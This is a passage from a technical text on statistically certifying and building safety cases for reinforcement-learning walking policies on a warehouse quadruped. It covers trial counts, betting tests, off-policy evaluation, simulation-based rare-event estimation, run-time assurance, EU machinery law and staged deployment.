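If the true fall rate is p, the robot gets through n independent episodes without a fall with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A robot that falls in exactly 1 episode in 1,000 has a 90% chance of completing 100 episodes, so a clean run of 100 is weak evidence. For 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that such a robot would pass at most 5% of the time:

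0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Showing with 95% confidence that a walking policy fails in at most 0.1% of episodes takes 2,995 episodes without a failure, or about 17 hours of walking at 20 seconds an episode. Reaching 99% confidence takes 4,603 episodes, or 26 hours. In general, n episodes without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure probability at 95% confidence. For the 20 trials common in robotics papers, *Physical AI* gives an exact limit of 13.9% if none fails.

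The 95% is a property of the test, not the probability that a policy is safe once it has passed. That probability also depends on how likely the policy was to be safe before the test.

Showing that a policy fails no more than once in a million hours would require three million hours without a failure. That is 342 years for one robot, or four months for a fleet of 1,000 all running the same unchanged policy. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that no method then available could demonstrate such extreme reliability for complex software. Testing and fixing gives diminishing returns because the faults that cause failures most often show up first. In data they cite on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

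The calculation assumes independent episodes. If all 17 hours take place on one randomly chosen floor, and one floor in 20 is dangerous, the owner has a 95% chance of missing the danger. *Physical AI* also warns that robot trials can be correlated when they share a setup or operator, or when the robot runs continuously. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers conservative bounds that don't need independence.

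The owner must also define failure carefully, because a robot that sits down instead of walking would pass a test that counts only falls. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an episode as failed if the robot breaks a safety limit or doesn't complete its task. The paper calculates a separate confidence limit for each combination of sensor and motor noise. With 25 combinations at 90% confidence, up to 2.5 of the limits would be wrong on average, so a map of safe conditions needs a stricter confidence level for each combination.

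### What a fall does to the count

One fall in 2,995 episodes raises the 95% upper limit on the fall rate to about 1.6 in 1,000, so the robot fails the test. An owner who wants to tolerate a fall must plan a longer test. The last column shows how often a good policy with a true fall rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass.

| Falls allowed | Episodes needed | Hours of walking | Chance that the good policy passes |
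|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 17 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 26 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 35 | 97% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 43 | 99% |

The shortest test would reject this policy about one time in four, even though the policy is ten times better than required. A test that allows one fall takes nine hours longer but is much less likely to reject the policy wrongly.

The owner has to choose a row before testing starts. If the owner plans 2,995 episodes, sees a fall, and extends the test to 4,742, then to 6,294 after a second fall, a policy exactly at the limit gets several chances to pass. Its chance of passing is 7.6% with two stages, 9.4% with three and 11% with four. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking robot policies, also warns about deciding when to stop while the results come in.

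### A test that can stop at any time

A betting test allows the owner to check the results after every episode. The owner starts with one unit of imaginary capital and repeatedly bets that the robot falls less often than the limit. After each episode,

new capital = old capital × [1 + b(m − Y)]

where m is the limit of 0.001, Y is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, and b is the size of the bet. With b = 0.5005, an episode without a fall raises the capital by 0.05% and a fall halves it. The robot passes when the capital reaches 20.

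If the true fall rate is at or above the limit, the bets don't make money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the owner checks it.

With this bet, the robot passes after 5,987 episodes without a fall, twice as many as the fixed test requires. Each fall adds about 1,385 episodes. Doubling the bet lowers the fall-free requirement to 2,995 episodes, the same as the fixed test, but a single fall then reduces the capital to zero.

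Stopping early saves more trials when researchers are comparing two policies to see which is better, because a large difference shows up quickly. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) finds that valid early stopping saves robot trials in these comparisons, including when researchers score partial progress.

### Starting again after an update

If the owner updates the policy after the test, the count of clean episodes goes back to zero. Littlewood and Strigini argue the same about software repairs, because a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount. The only way they see to gain confidence in the repaired program is to run it for a long time without failure. A quadruped updated weekly would need about 865 hours of testing a year.

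It is tempting to count the old policy's record towards the new one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate how much the old record can support. If the old system fails with known probability p, and an assessor is confident to degree c that the new one is no worse, then before any new tests the expected failure probability can be as high as

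1 − c(1 − p)

With an old fall rate of 0.0005 and 99% confidence in the new policy, the formula gives 0.0105, ten times the quadruped's limit. For the remaining 1%, it assumes that the new policy always falls.

They also show that starting from beliefs about the old system when assessing the new one can be too optimistic, even when the new one is certainly better. Suppose the old policy was equally likely to have a fall rate of zero or 1%, and the new policy is equally likely to have a rate of zero or 0.1%. After 1,000 episodes without a fall, the expected fall rate is 0.00004% under the beliefs about the old policy and 0.027% under those about the new one. The second estimate is higher because a 0.1% fall rate could easily produce no falls in 1,000 episodes, whereas a 1% rate would almost certainly produce at least one.

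Training methods that test repeatedly also have to restart the count of runs without a failure each time the policy is retrained, as Curcio and colleagues do. They need 459 such runs to show a failure probability below 1% at 99% confidence. Four versions of soft actor-critic failed this check even though training had converged, with violation rates of 2.6% to 14% on the cart-pole and 5% to 48% on the quadrotor.

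Repeated testing also gives bad policies more chances to pass. If the owner tests 20 policies that are all exactly at the limit, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A series of updates therefore needs a cap on the total chance of wrongly passing a policy.

### Judging a policy before it acts

Testing a new policy directly means running the robot on a policy that may be unsafe. If a safe policy is already running, the engineer can use its data to evaluate the new one instead, provided that the safe policy chooses actions at random and the engineer records their probabilities.

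Suppose the safe policy takes a long stride 10% of the time and a short one 90% of the time, and the new policy would take each half the time. The engineer weights each recorded long stride by its probability ratio, 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each short stride by 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. If 1,000 recorded strides include two falls, both after long strides, the new policy's estimated fall rate is 2 × 5/1,000, or 1%. This estimate is correct if long strides cause a fall 2% of the time and short ones never do.

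Over an episode, the ratios multiply. If ρₜ is the ratio at step t, the new policy's expected cost is the average, over the safe policy's episodes, of

ρ₀c₀ + γρ₀ρ₁c₁ + γ²ρ₀ρ₁ρ₂c₂ + …

The estimate needs no model of the robot, because the physics is the same under both policies and cancels out of the ratios. The difficulty is that the product of the ratios can become very large. A ratio of 1.2 at each of 100 steps gives a product of about 80 million, while a ratio of 1.01 gives 2.7.

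In practice, ratios above and below 1 partly cancel, but the weights of long episodes still vary widely. Suppose two Gaussian policies have the same standard deviations and a KL divergence of 0.01 in every state, a common target for one PPO update. After 1,000 steps, the typical weight is about 0.00005, although the average weight is exactly 1. About one episode in 256,000 carries half of the total weight. An ordinary data set contains no such episode, so the estimated cost of late falls will be close to zero even if the new policy falls often.

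### Dejavu: testing each update on a safe policy's data

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, combine this weighting with a betting test in Dejavu. A baseline policy that meets the cost limit operates the real system. Dejavu trains a candidate policy in a simulator, starting from the baseline and using a KL penalty to keep the two close. It then freezes the candidate and uses the baseline's real episodes to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost.

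The computer caps the running product of ratios at 2.7 so that no single episode can dominate the estimate. It checks the result after every 32 or 64 new episodes. If the upper bound on the candidate's cost falls below the cost limit, the candidate becomes the new baseline. If the data budget runs out or the candidate seems unlikely to pass, the computer rejects it and trains another. An inaccurate simulator makes good candidates harder to find and certify, but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

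To cover an unlimited number of updates, Tangri and Calliess split a total error budget into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, which add up to 1. With their budget of 7.5%, the simplest version gives:

| Test | Allowed chance of a wrong pass | Capital needed | Approximate data compared with the first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.75% | 27 | 1 |
| 2nd | 1.25% | 80 | 1.3 times |
| 3rd | 0.625% | 160 | 1.5 times |
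| 100th | 0.0007% | 135,000 | 3.6 times |

The data requirement grows slowly because capital compounds. Dejavu reduces it further by keeping the recorded episodes after a refusal, so the next candidate may pass without new data. After a pass, it discards the episodes but carries that test's error allowance forward, which is valid because a correct pass uses none of the error budget. If every candidate passes, the allowance settles near 4.8% instead of shrinking towards zero.

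Under the theorem, the probability of ever deploying a policy that exceeds the cost limit is at most 10%, including 2.5% for the chance that the first baseline was unsafe.

### What Dejavu assumes and what it certifies

The theorem assumes that the first policy is safe or has passed a test, and that the cost of each step has a known maximum. Episodes must be independent, start from a fixed distribution and come from a machine that doesn't change, even through wear. The engineer also can't use the current baseline's data or test results to train or choose the next candidate. Adjusting the simulator after seeing why a candidate failed would break this rule.

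Finally, the product of ratios must never exceed the cap. When it does, the cap removes some weight and the test underestimates the cost. The average share of weight that remains should be 1, but it was 0.98, 0.92 and 0.80 on the three benchmarks. If 20% of the weight were missing at every step, the test could in theory underestimate the cost by up to 20 on the last benchmark, where the cost limit is 5. The guarantee doesn't strictly hold there, but the real error is probably much smaller, because products of ratios have had less time to grow early in an episode, when discounted costs count most.

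All three benchmarks use one simulator in place of the real system and a deliberately optimistic one for training. A simulated cheetah must stay below a speed limit, a point robot must avoid hazards, and an agent must cross a lake while avoiding icy tiles. Tangri and Calliess ran each method with 20 random seeds.

| Method | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dejavu | Within its 10% error budget on all three | Highest of the safe methods |
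| High-confidence policy improvement, an earlier off-policy test | Safe | Barely improved |
| SPiDR | Safe, after tuning for each benchmark | Lower than Dejavu |
| CPO, trained directly on the "real" system | Often over the cost limit | Highest |

Even 20 safe runs out of 20 would only support a limit of 13.9%, so the theorem is the main evidence for the 10% figure. Dejavu used an average of 9.6 million steps of baseline data on the cheetah, 8.7 million on the point robot and 0.8 million on the lake. At the quadruped's command rate, 9.6 million steps would take 53 hours.

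Dejavu certifies expected discounted cost, with a discount factor of 0.99 in these experiments. At that setting, most of the quadruped's late falls would barely affect the certified cost. Certifying the undiscounted fall rate for the first update would take at least 17,850 baseline episodes without a fall, or 99 hours, assuming the same cap and half-capital bets. This is six times as long as testing the candidate directly, but the baseline can collect the data during normal operation, and the candidate never has to run before it passes.

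### SPoRt: limiting the change from a safe policy

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, limit the probability of a violation instead of an expected cost. They start with a safe base policy and measure an upper limit on its violation probability in direct trials. The new policy may not make any action more than α times as probable as the base policy does, in any state. Over T steps, every possible run is then at most αᵀ times as likely as before. Adding up all the runs that contain a violation gives

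violation probability of new policy ≤ αᵀ × violation probability of base policy

The guarantee holds before the new policy has run. At each step, the robot solves a small optimisation problem to find the action distribution within the ratio limit that is closest to the new policy's, then draws its action from that distribution. PPO can train the policy with this correction in place.

Ordinary PPO also uses probability ratios, but it compares each policy with the previous one. Even if every ratio stayed below 1.2, which clipping doesn't ensure, ten updates could make an action about 6.2 times as probable as at the start. SPoRt compares every policy with the same base policy, so its bound doesn't change with the number of updates.

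The bound is very strict over long episodes. Suppose the quadruped's base policy has a certified fall rate of 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 episodes without a fall to establish. To keep the new policy's fall rate below 1 in 1,000 over 1,000-step episodes, the bound requires α to be at most 1.0023. With a Gaussian policy, the mean command for one joint could then move by only about 0.2% of its standard deviation, and the mean commands for the other joints could not change at all.

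Cloete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal without touching a hazard. They slowed the controller tenfold and cut the episode to 21 steps to keep the bound useful. They used about 10,000 trials to bound the base policy's violation probability at 0.9%. With α = 1.12, the bound was 10% and the robot reached the goal about 2% sooner. With α = 1.25, the bound reached 100%.

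The policy trained with the correction was much safer than the bound guaranteed. Even at α = 100, 1,000 trials supported an upper limit of about 2.5% on the probability of a violation, and the policy reached the goal 14% sooner than the base policy. An owner who can run direct trials may therefore prefer to use SPoRt to produce a cautious candidate and then test it.

### Replacing some physical trials with simulation

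Simulated trials are cheap but biased. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct the bias by running some trials both in the simulator and on the robot, with matching objects and starting positions. Their estimate is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the matched trials

For example, if a policy succeeds in 90% of simulated trials, but its success rate in matched trials is 10 percentage points lower on the robot than in simulation, its estimated success rate on the robot is 80%. The confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in both the simulated success rate and the difference between simulation and robot.

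One test used 60 matched trials to evaluate two policies that pick up and place objects with a real robot arm. The method reduced the number of physical trials needed by over 25% when the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and by over 20% when it was 0.59. There was no reduction when the correlation was about zero.

Simulated episodes help less when falls are rare. Sixty matched episodes without a fall can't rule out a 4% risk of real falls that the simulator misses. Showing that this risk is below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence still takes about 3,000 physical episodes, however many simulated ones the engineer adds.

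### Estimating very rare failures

An engineer can use a good simulator to study failures that are too rare to test for directly. But with plain random simulation, estimating a failure probability of one in a million to within about 10% takes 100 million runs.

Importance sampling simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for this with weights. Suppose a hard shove occurs in 1 episode in 10,000 and causes a fall 10% of the time. The engineer simulates 1,000 episodes with a hard shove in half of them and sees 50 falls. Each fall gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Plain simulation would take about five million episodes to produce 50 falls.

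The estimate can be far too low if the engineer picks the wrong conditions. For example, if the robot also falls when a foot catches on a cable, testing with extra shoves won't reveal those falls. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) gives an estimator with guarantees for a finite number of samples.

Subset simulation divides a rare failure into a chain of more common events. The engineer might first estimate how often the robot tilts by more than 10°, then how often those runs go on to exceed 15°, and so on until it falls. Six stages with a probability of 10% each give a failure probability of one in a million. With 1,000 independent runs per stage, the typical error is about 23%. Plain simulation would need 18 million runs to match that. Implementations usually generate later runs from earlier ones, which makes the runs correlated and the error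 larger. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that too few runs per stage can make the result badly wrong.

Both techniques estimate the failure rate of the simulated robot. An error in the simulator's friction or motor delay could change a rate of one in a million by a large factor, and no practical number of physical trials would reveal the difference. The estimates are therefore most useful for comparing designs and finding the main causes of failure. The claim about the real robot still depends on physical trials.

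## Making the safety case for deployment

The trials in the last section support only a claim about how often the robot falls. The owner also needs to know whether a fall would hurt anybody, and whether the robot could cause harm without falling. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It gives a requirement for each hazard and evidence that each requirement is met. It also records what remains uncertain and who accepted the remaining risk.

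### From intended use to hazards

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, sets out a sensible order for assessing risk. The manufacturer first defines the limits of the machine's use, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, then lists the hazards, estimates how severe and how likely each one is, and decides which risks it must reduce.

Suppose the quadruped will carry parts weighing up to 5 kg around a warehouse that is closed to the public. The floor is dry and level, the robot walks at up to 1 m/s, and trained staff use the same aisles. Foreseeable misuse includes giving the robot a heavier load, running it on a wet floor, and deliberately shoving it.

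The owner's limit of one fall in 1,000 episodes still allows many falls in daily use. A robot that walks for four hours a day completes 720 episodes, so at the limit it would fall about 180 times in a year of 250 working days. If somebody is close enough to be hit during 2% of its walking time, about 3.6 of those falls would happen within reach of a person. Passing the 17-hour trial therefore doesn't make the robot safe to work beside.

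The most effective response is to keep people away from a robot that can still topple. The regulation requires manufacturers to eliminate hazards where possible, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about what is left. A fenced lane would remove most of the risk here. If the robot has to share the aisles, a sensor must detect people early enough for it to stop. The necessary distance is

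v_p × (t + v/b) + v × t + v²/(2b) + reach

where v_p is the person's walking speed, v is the robot's speed, t is the reaction time and b is the robot's braking. With a person at 1.6 m/s, a robot at 1 m/s, a reaction time of 0.2 s, braking of 2 m/s² and a reach of 0.6 m, the distance is 2.2 m. A robot that has stopped can still fall over, however. If it needs another second to lie down, the person can come 1.6 m closer in that time, and the distance rises to 3.8 m. Halving the robot's speed brings it down to 3.1 m. In a busy aisle the robot would spend much of the day on the floor, which is another argument for the fence.

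If the sensor misses one person in 100, the expected number of falls next to a person drops from 3.6 a year to 0.036, or one every 28 years. A fleet of 100 such robots would still have 3.6 of these falls a year. This calculation assumes that misses and falls are independent, but a hard knock could blind the sensor and topple the robot.

### Matching each hazard to a control

| Hazard | Requirement | Main control | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
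|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot falls on a person | Nobody within reach while it can topple | Person sensor that makes it stop and lie down | 299 approaches without a miss, for a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence | People behind shelves, a dirty sensor |
| Robot falls and drops its load | Fewer than 1 fall in 1,000 episodes | The walking policy | 2,995 trials without a fall | Floors and loads outside the trials |
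| Robot walks into a person | Speed and contact force below set limits | Separate speed monitor, padding | Measured speeds and impact forces | A slide on a wet floor |
| Leg traps a finger | No gap that can close on a finger | Covers, torque limits in the motor drives | Inspection and force measurements | Worn or missing covers |
| Policy commands an extreme joint movement | Commands stay in range for all normal readings | Filter that caps each command | Proof about a single decision | Sensor readings outside the assumed range |
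| Power fails | Robot sinks without trapping anybody | Damped joints | Repeated power-cut tests | Steep ramps |

Only the control in the second row depends on the fall rate, which took most of the training effort. The other controls work outside the policy, so an engineer can test them without knowing how PPO trained the network.

Stopping creates its own hazard. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy supply to its actuators. A standing quadruped would collapse if it did this immediately, so it has to lie down first or use the regulation's "operational stop", which leaves the power on while the control system monitors the stopped condition. Either way, the stop needs its own tests, including some that begin mid-stride.

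### AMLAS, a method for arguing about learned components

The table covers the whole robot. For the learned component inside it, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides argument templates and a process for producing the evidence. AMLAS has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, counts 34 pieces of evidence in the full AMLAS process. The SMIRK safety case presents its argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to the claims and evidence below it.

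AMLAS was designed for offline supervised learning, as *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes. In that setting, an engineer can check a fixed set of images for mistakes. A reinforcement learner produces its own data by acting, and a single action is rarely safe or unsafe by itself. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL.

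The largest change is to data management, where the simulator takes the place of the data set. The engineer therefore has to argue that the simulator reproduces the real dynamics, covers the operating environment, and has simulated sensors that match the real ones. Training also has to visit important states often enough. This stage produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers never see it while building the policy. At the deployment stage, the log of faulty behaviour also has to change, to record sequences of states instead of single outputs.

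Imrie and colleagues use the example of a simulated delivery vehicle that has to avoid one obstacle and limit its time in eight unsafe zones. Its policy is trained with deep deterministic policy gradient, an off-policy method. The vehicle must reach the goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide in at most 10% of missions.

| Test | Missions | Reached goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
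|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verification, random starts | 500 | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verification, starts near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed both general tests but missed two of its requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the team should revise its plans. The example shows why somebody other than the developer should choose the hard cases.

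It also shows how easily a safety case can claim too much. With 1,000 missions, a result of 60.2% is compatible with a true success rate between about 57% and 63%, so the developers' test didn't establish that the policy met the 60% requirement. The targeted result of 57.6% doesn't establish that it failed, either. The limit of 20 time steps appears to apply to each mission, but the tests compare it with an average, and many missions could exceed 20 even when the average is 15.9.

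The verification team also built a simplified probabilistic model from 5,000 missions and checked the requirements on it. The printed formulas swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so they would require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results, 60.4% successes and 5.8% collisions, suggest that the software used the right codes. Even so, a second person should check the translation of written requirements into formulas.

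### Run-time assurance under ASTM F3269

Another approach bases the safety case on the components around the learned one, because the learned component may never be trusted enough. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269, takes this approach for uncrewed aircraft. Its design resembles the Simplex architecture, with a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function around an untrusted "complex function". An input manager checks the sensor data before the monitor or the recovery function uses them.

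The standard separates the trigger threshold, which starts the recovery when crossed, from the predefined bounds, which are crossed only if the whole arrangement has failed. For the quadruped, the threshold could be crossed when a person comes within 3.8 m, and the bound when a person comes within 0.6 m while the robot can still topple. The designer has to account for every delay between the two, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

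F3269 also requires the designer to work out the protection's coverage, which is the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect trouble and at least one recovery function can deal with it. Suppose the evidence for lying down applies to slopes of up to 10°, and the evidence for the person sensor applies to light levels above 50 lux. A bright 15° ramp is then outside the coverage, and so is a level aisle with the lights off. The designer must make sure the machine operates only inside the coverage, so this robot would have to measure both slope and light.

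The monitor, switch and recovery function all need conventional evidence, at a level that depends on the hazard. A learned recovery policy with no proof or adequate trial record is therefore a second untrusted function. ASTM also warns against using run-time assurance to make up for a poor complex function, and recommends setting an acceptable false-alarm rate.

In return, the designer can upgrade the untrusted function after certification with little change to the approval. In one of the standard's examples, the untrusted function is the human pilot of an F-16 fighter, and an automatic system takes over just before the aircraft would hit the ground.

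### European law in December 2026

The Machinery Directive governs new machines in the European Union until 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces it. The Regulation will apply to the quadruped, but it exempts road vehicles, most aircraft, machines designed for military or police use, and machines designed for research and temporary use in laboratories.

The regulation requires manufacturers to involve an outside assessment body if a safety function uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", but it doesn't define that phrase. Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the phrase might cover only systems that keep learning after delivery, or also systems whose parameters stay fixed after training. Nearly every PPO policy in service has parameters that stay fixed after training.

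It is also unclear whether walking is a safety function, which the regulation defines as a function that serves a protective measure. A learned person detector that stops the robot clearly qualifies. A walking policy is meant to move the load, but its failure can cause the robot to land on someone's foot. A manufacturer can avoid much of this uncertainty by assigning the protective functions to conventional sensors and software.

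Machines that keep learning in service face stricter limits. The risk assessment must include hazards the manufacturer can foresee from the machine's intended evolution. The control system must prevent any change to its settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes in a learning phase. A self-evolving machine with some autonomy must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times. A quadruped that ran ordinary PPO updates in the aisles would have great difficulty meeting these conditions, because PPO does not rule out hazardous updates.

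*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed machinery from the products to which the European AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly. Those rules would have added a second set of duties. Instead, the European Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The same date now applies to AI safety components in products that remain directly under the Act's rules, such as medical devices.

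The new regulation also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The walking policy would probably meet the second test. But under the regulation's preamble, systems meant solely for automation or better performance do not serve a safety function, so a manufacturer could argue that the policy is not a safety component.

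Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that the change followed lobbying by parts of the machinery industry and leaves a regulatory gap until the Commission acts. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) treats it as a reorganisation of duties and stresses that the existing safety requirements still apply in full. Both points are fair, because from January the quadruped's maker must prevent hazardous control errors, but the detailed AI duties on quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting don't yet apply to it. EUROGIP adds that in August 2026 no harmonised standard under the Machinery Regulation dealt with AI. Until one does, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

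### Standards for robots, vehicles and aircraft

ISO 10218-1, ISO's main safety standard for industrial robots, applies only to workplaces without public access (ISO, 2025). It treats the robot as an incomplete machine, which a factory completes by adding tools and guards. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that must balance, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

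ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. ISO still listed it as a committee draft in June 2026, and a second part on integrating such robots into workplaces is to follow. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European version that began in January 2026. The quadruped's owner can use the draft as a list of hazards but can't claim compliance, because the standard isn't finished.

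For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers safety-related AI components. UL 4600 calls for a safety case covering a whole autonomous vehicle and its operation, but doesn't set a minimum level of driving performance. In aviation, the EU Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 guidance covered supervised and unsupervised learning and left reinforcement learning for later. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE limited the first version of their joint process, ARP6983/ED-324, to supervised learning that ends before deployment. The July 2026 regulation also requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components.

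| Document | What it covers | Reinforcement learning and learning in service |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Learned component | Supervised learning only, before deployment |
| AMLAS-RL | Learned component | Reinforcement learning, including final training on the machine |
| ASTM F3269 | Protection around an untrusted function | Lists reinforcement learning as a keyword and allows upgrades |
| Machinery Regulation | Whole machine | Has rules for self-evolving behaviour and learning phases |
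| ISO 10218-1 | Whole industrial robot | Scope mentions neither |
| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Whole balancing robot | Scope mentions neither |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | AI in general |
| UL 4600 | Whole autonomous vehicle | Machine learning in general |
| EASA's 2024 guidance | Learned component in aviation | Excludes both |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Learned component in aviation | First version excludes both |

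The quadruped's owner would need at least a standard or regulation for the whole machine and a method such as AMLAS-RL for the policy.

### Two deployments and an incident

The best-known flight tests of policies trained by reinforcement learning used the X-62A, a modified F-16. The US defence research agency DARPA reported in April 2024 that AI agents had flown it in 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and fought a practice dogfight against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, but didn't need to during the dogfights. The test team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to head-on passes, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other.

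DARPA also reported more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during the programme. This was possible because the safety of each flight did not depend on the agent alone. A warehouse robot has no pilot to provide that backup, however, and a few dozen flights with changing software can't establish a failure rate for any one version.

In 2024, Boston Dynamics described a more limited use of reinforcement learning for Spot, its commercial quadruped. A learned policy chooses settings for a conventional controller, which still commands the legs. This limits what a bad output from the policy can do, but the robot can still fall.

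In February 2025, a Unitree H1 humanoid lurched towards spectators at a festival in Tianjin, China, and staff pulled it back. Organisers called it a robot failure, which could mean a fault in the controller, a sensor, the hardware or the remote operation. It isn't clear whether the robot was running a learned policy. A safety case for such an event should therefore not rest on the policy's record. The barrier and the handlers offered some protection whatever the cause.

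### Staged release and logging

The owner should release the quadruped in steps, each with fewer protections than the last. It might walk first in a harness, then in an empty aisle, then at half speed among trained staff, and finally at full speed. Each step needs a written condition for moving on and another for going back.

Starting with one robot also limits the harm from a mistake. If an update raised the fall rate to 5 in 1,000, one robot would fall about 3.6 times a day, and a fleet of 20 would fall about 72 times. The owner could restore the previous version whenever a robot falls four times in a day. A robot exactly at the permitted rate would trigger a rollback about once in 160 days. The faulty update would have a 49% chance of triggering one on its first day and a 74% chance within two days.

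Logs make such rules possible and help explain failures. The Machinery Regulation requires self-evolving machines to be able to record data on their software's safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. For all control systems, it requires a log of interventions and new safety-software versions that covers the five years after each upload. The quadruped's log should also include the policy version, the sensor readings, the commands and every intervention by a filter. Recording 48 numbers 50 times a second for four hours a day takes only about 35 GB a year.

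### A retrained policy is a new version

Each policy needs its own version number, even if only a few of its parameters have changed. The safety case should list the evidence that depends on that version.

| Evidence | After retraining | After a heavier load | At a new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers and torque limits | Still valid | Recheck the torque limits | Still valid |
| Person sensor and stopping distance | Test stopping again | Test stopping again | Test lighting and blind spots |
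| Proof about a single decision | Repeat | Still valid if readings stay in range | Still valid if readings stay in range |
| Fall trials | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |

Covers and torque limits still work after a policy update because they don't depend on the policy. The results of the stopping test may no longer hold, because the new policy could slow the robot differently or leave it in a worse posture when it has to lie down.

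The legal threshold for a new machine is higher. Under the Machinery Regulation, a modification is substantial if the manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new guards that change the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength. If an owner retrained the quadruped for heavier loads and then had to add supports to keep it upright, the change could meet this definition, and the owner would then take on the manufacturer's duties. A planned update would not count. The old fall trials would be out of date in both cases, so the owner shouldn't use the legal definition to decide when to repeat them.

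### Confirmation bias and the final signature

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, objected in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The standard example is the British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that the aircraft's long record meant it was already safe.

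Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, focused on the main risks, and understandable to the people who run the equipment. Assurance researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose writing down each reason a claim might be false, then recording how the team answered it. The hidden verification plan in AMLAS-RL has the same purpose, and in the delivery-vehicle example it revealed a weakness that the developers' test had missed.

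These replies reduce the bias only if the reviewers can stop the release. A list of doubts is of little use if the developers write it themselves and nobody has to answer it. Leveson's alternative is to look for ways the system could be unsafe, as the adversarial searches in the section on changed conditions do for the quadruped. The results of those searches belong in the safety case even when the robot fails.

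The manufacturer signs the declaration that a machine meets European law, and a company that builds a robot for its own use counts as the manufacturer. Inside the company, the head of the independent verification team should sign for the evidence, and the person responsible for the warehouse should sign for the remaining risk. Whoever accepts that risk should know that if the person sensor fails, there would be 3.6 falls a year next to somebody, and should have the authority to take the robot out of service.
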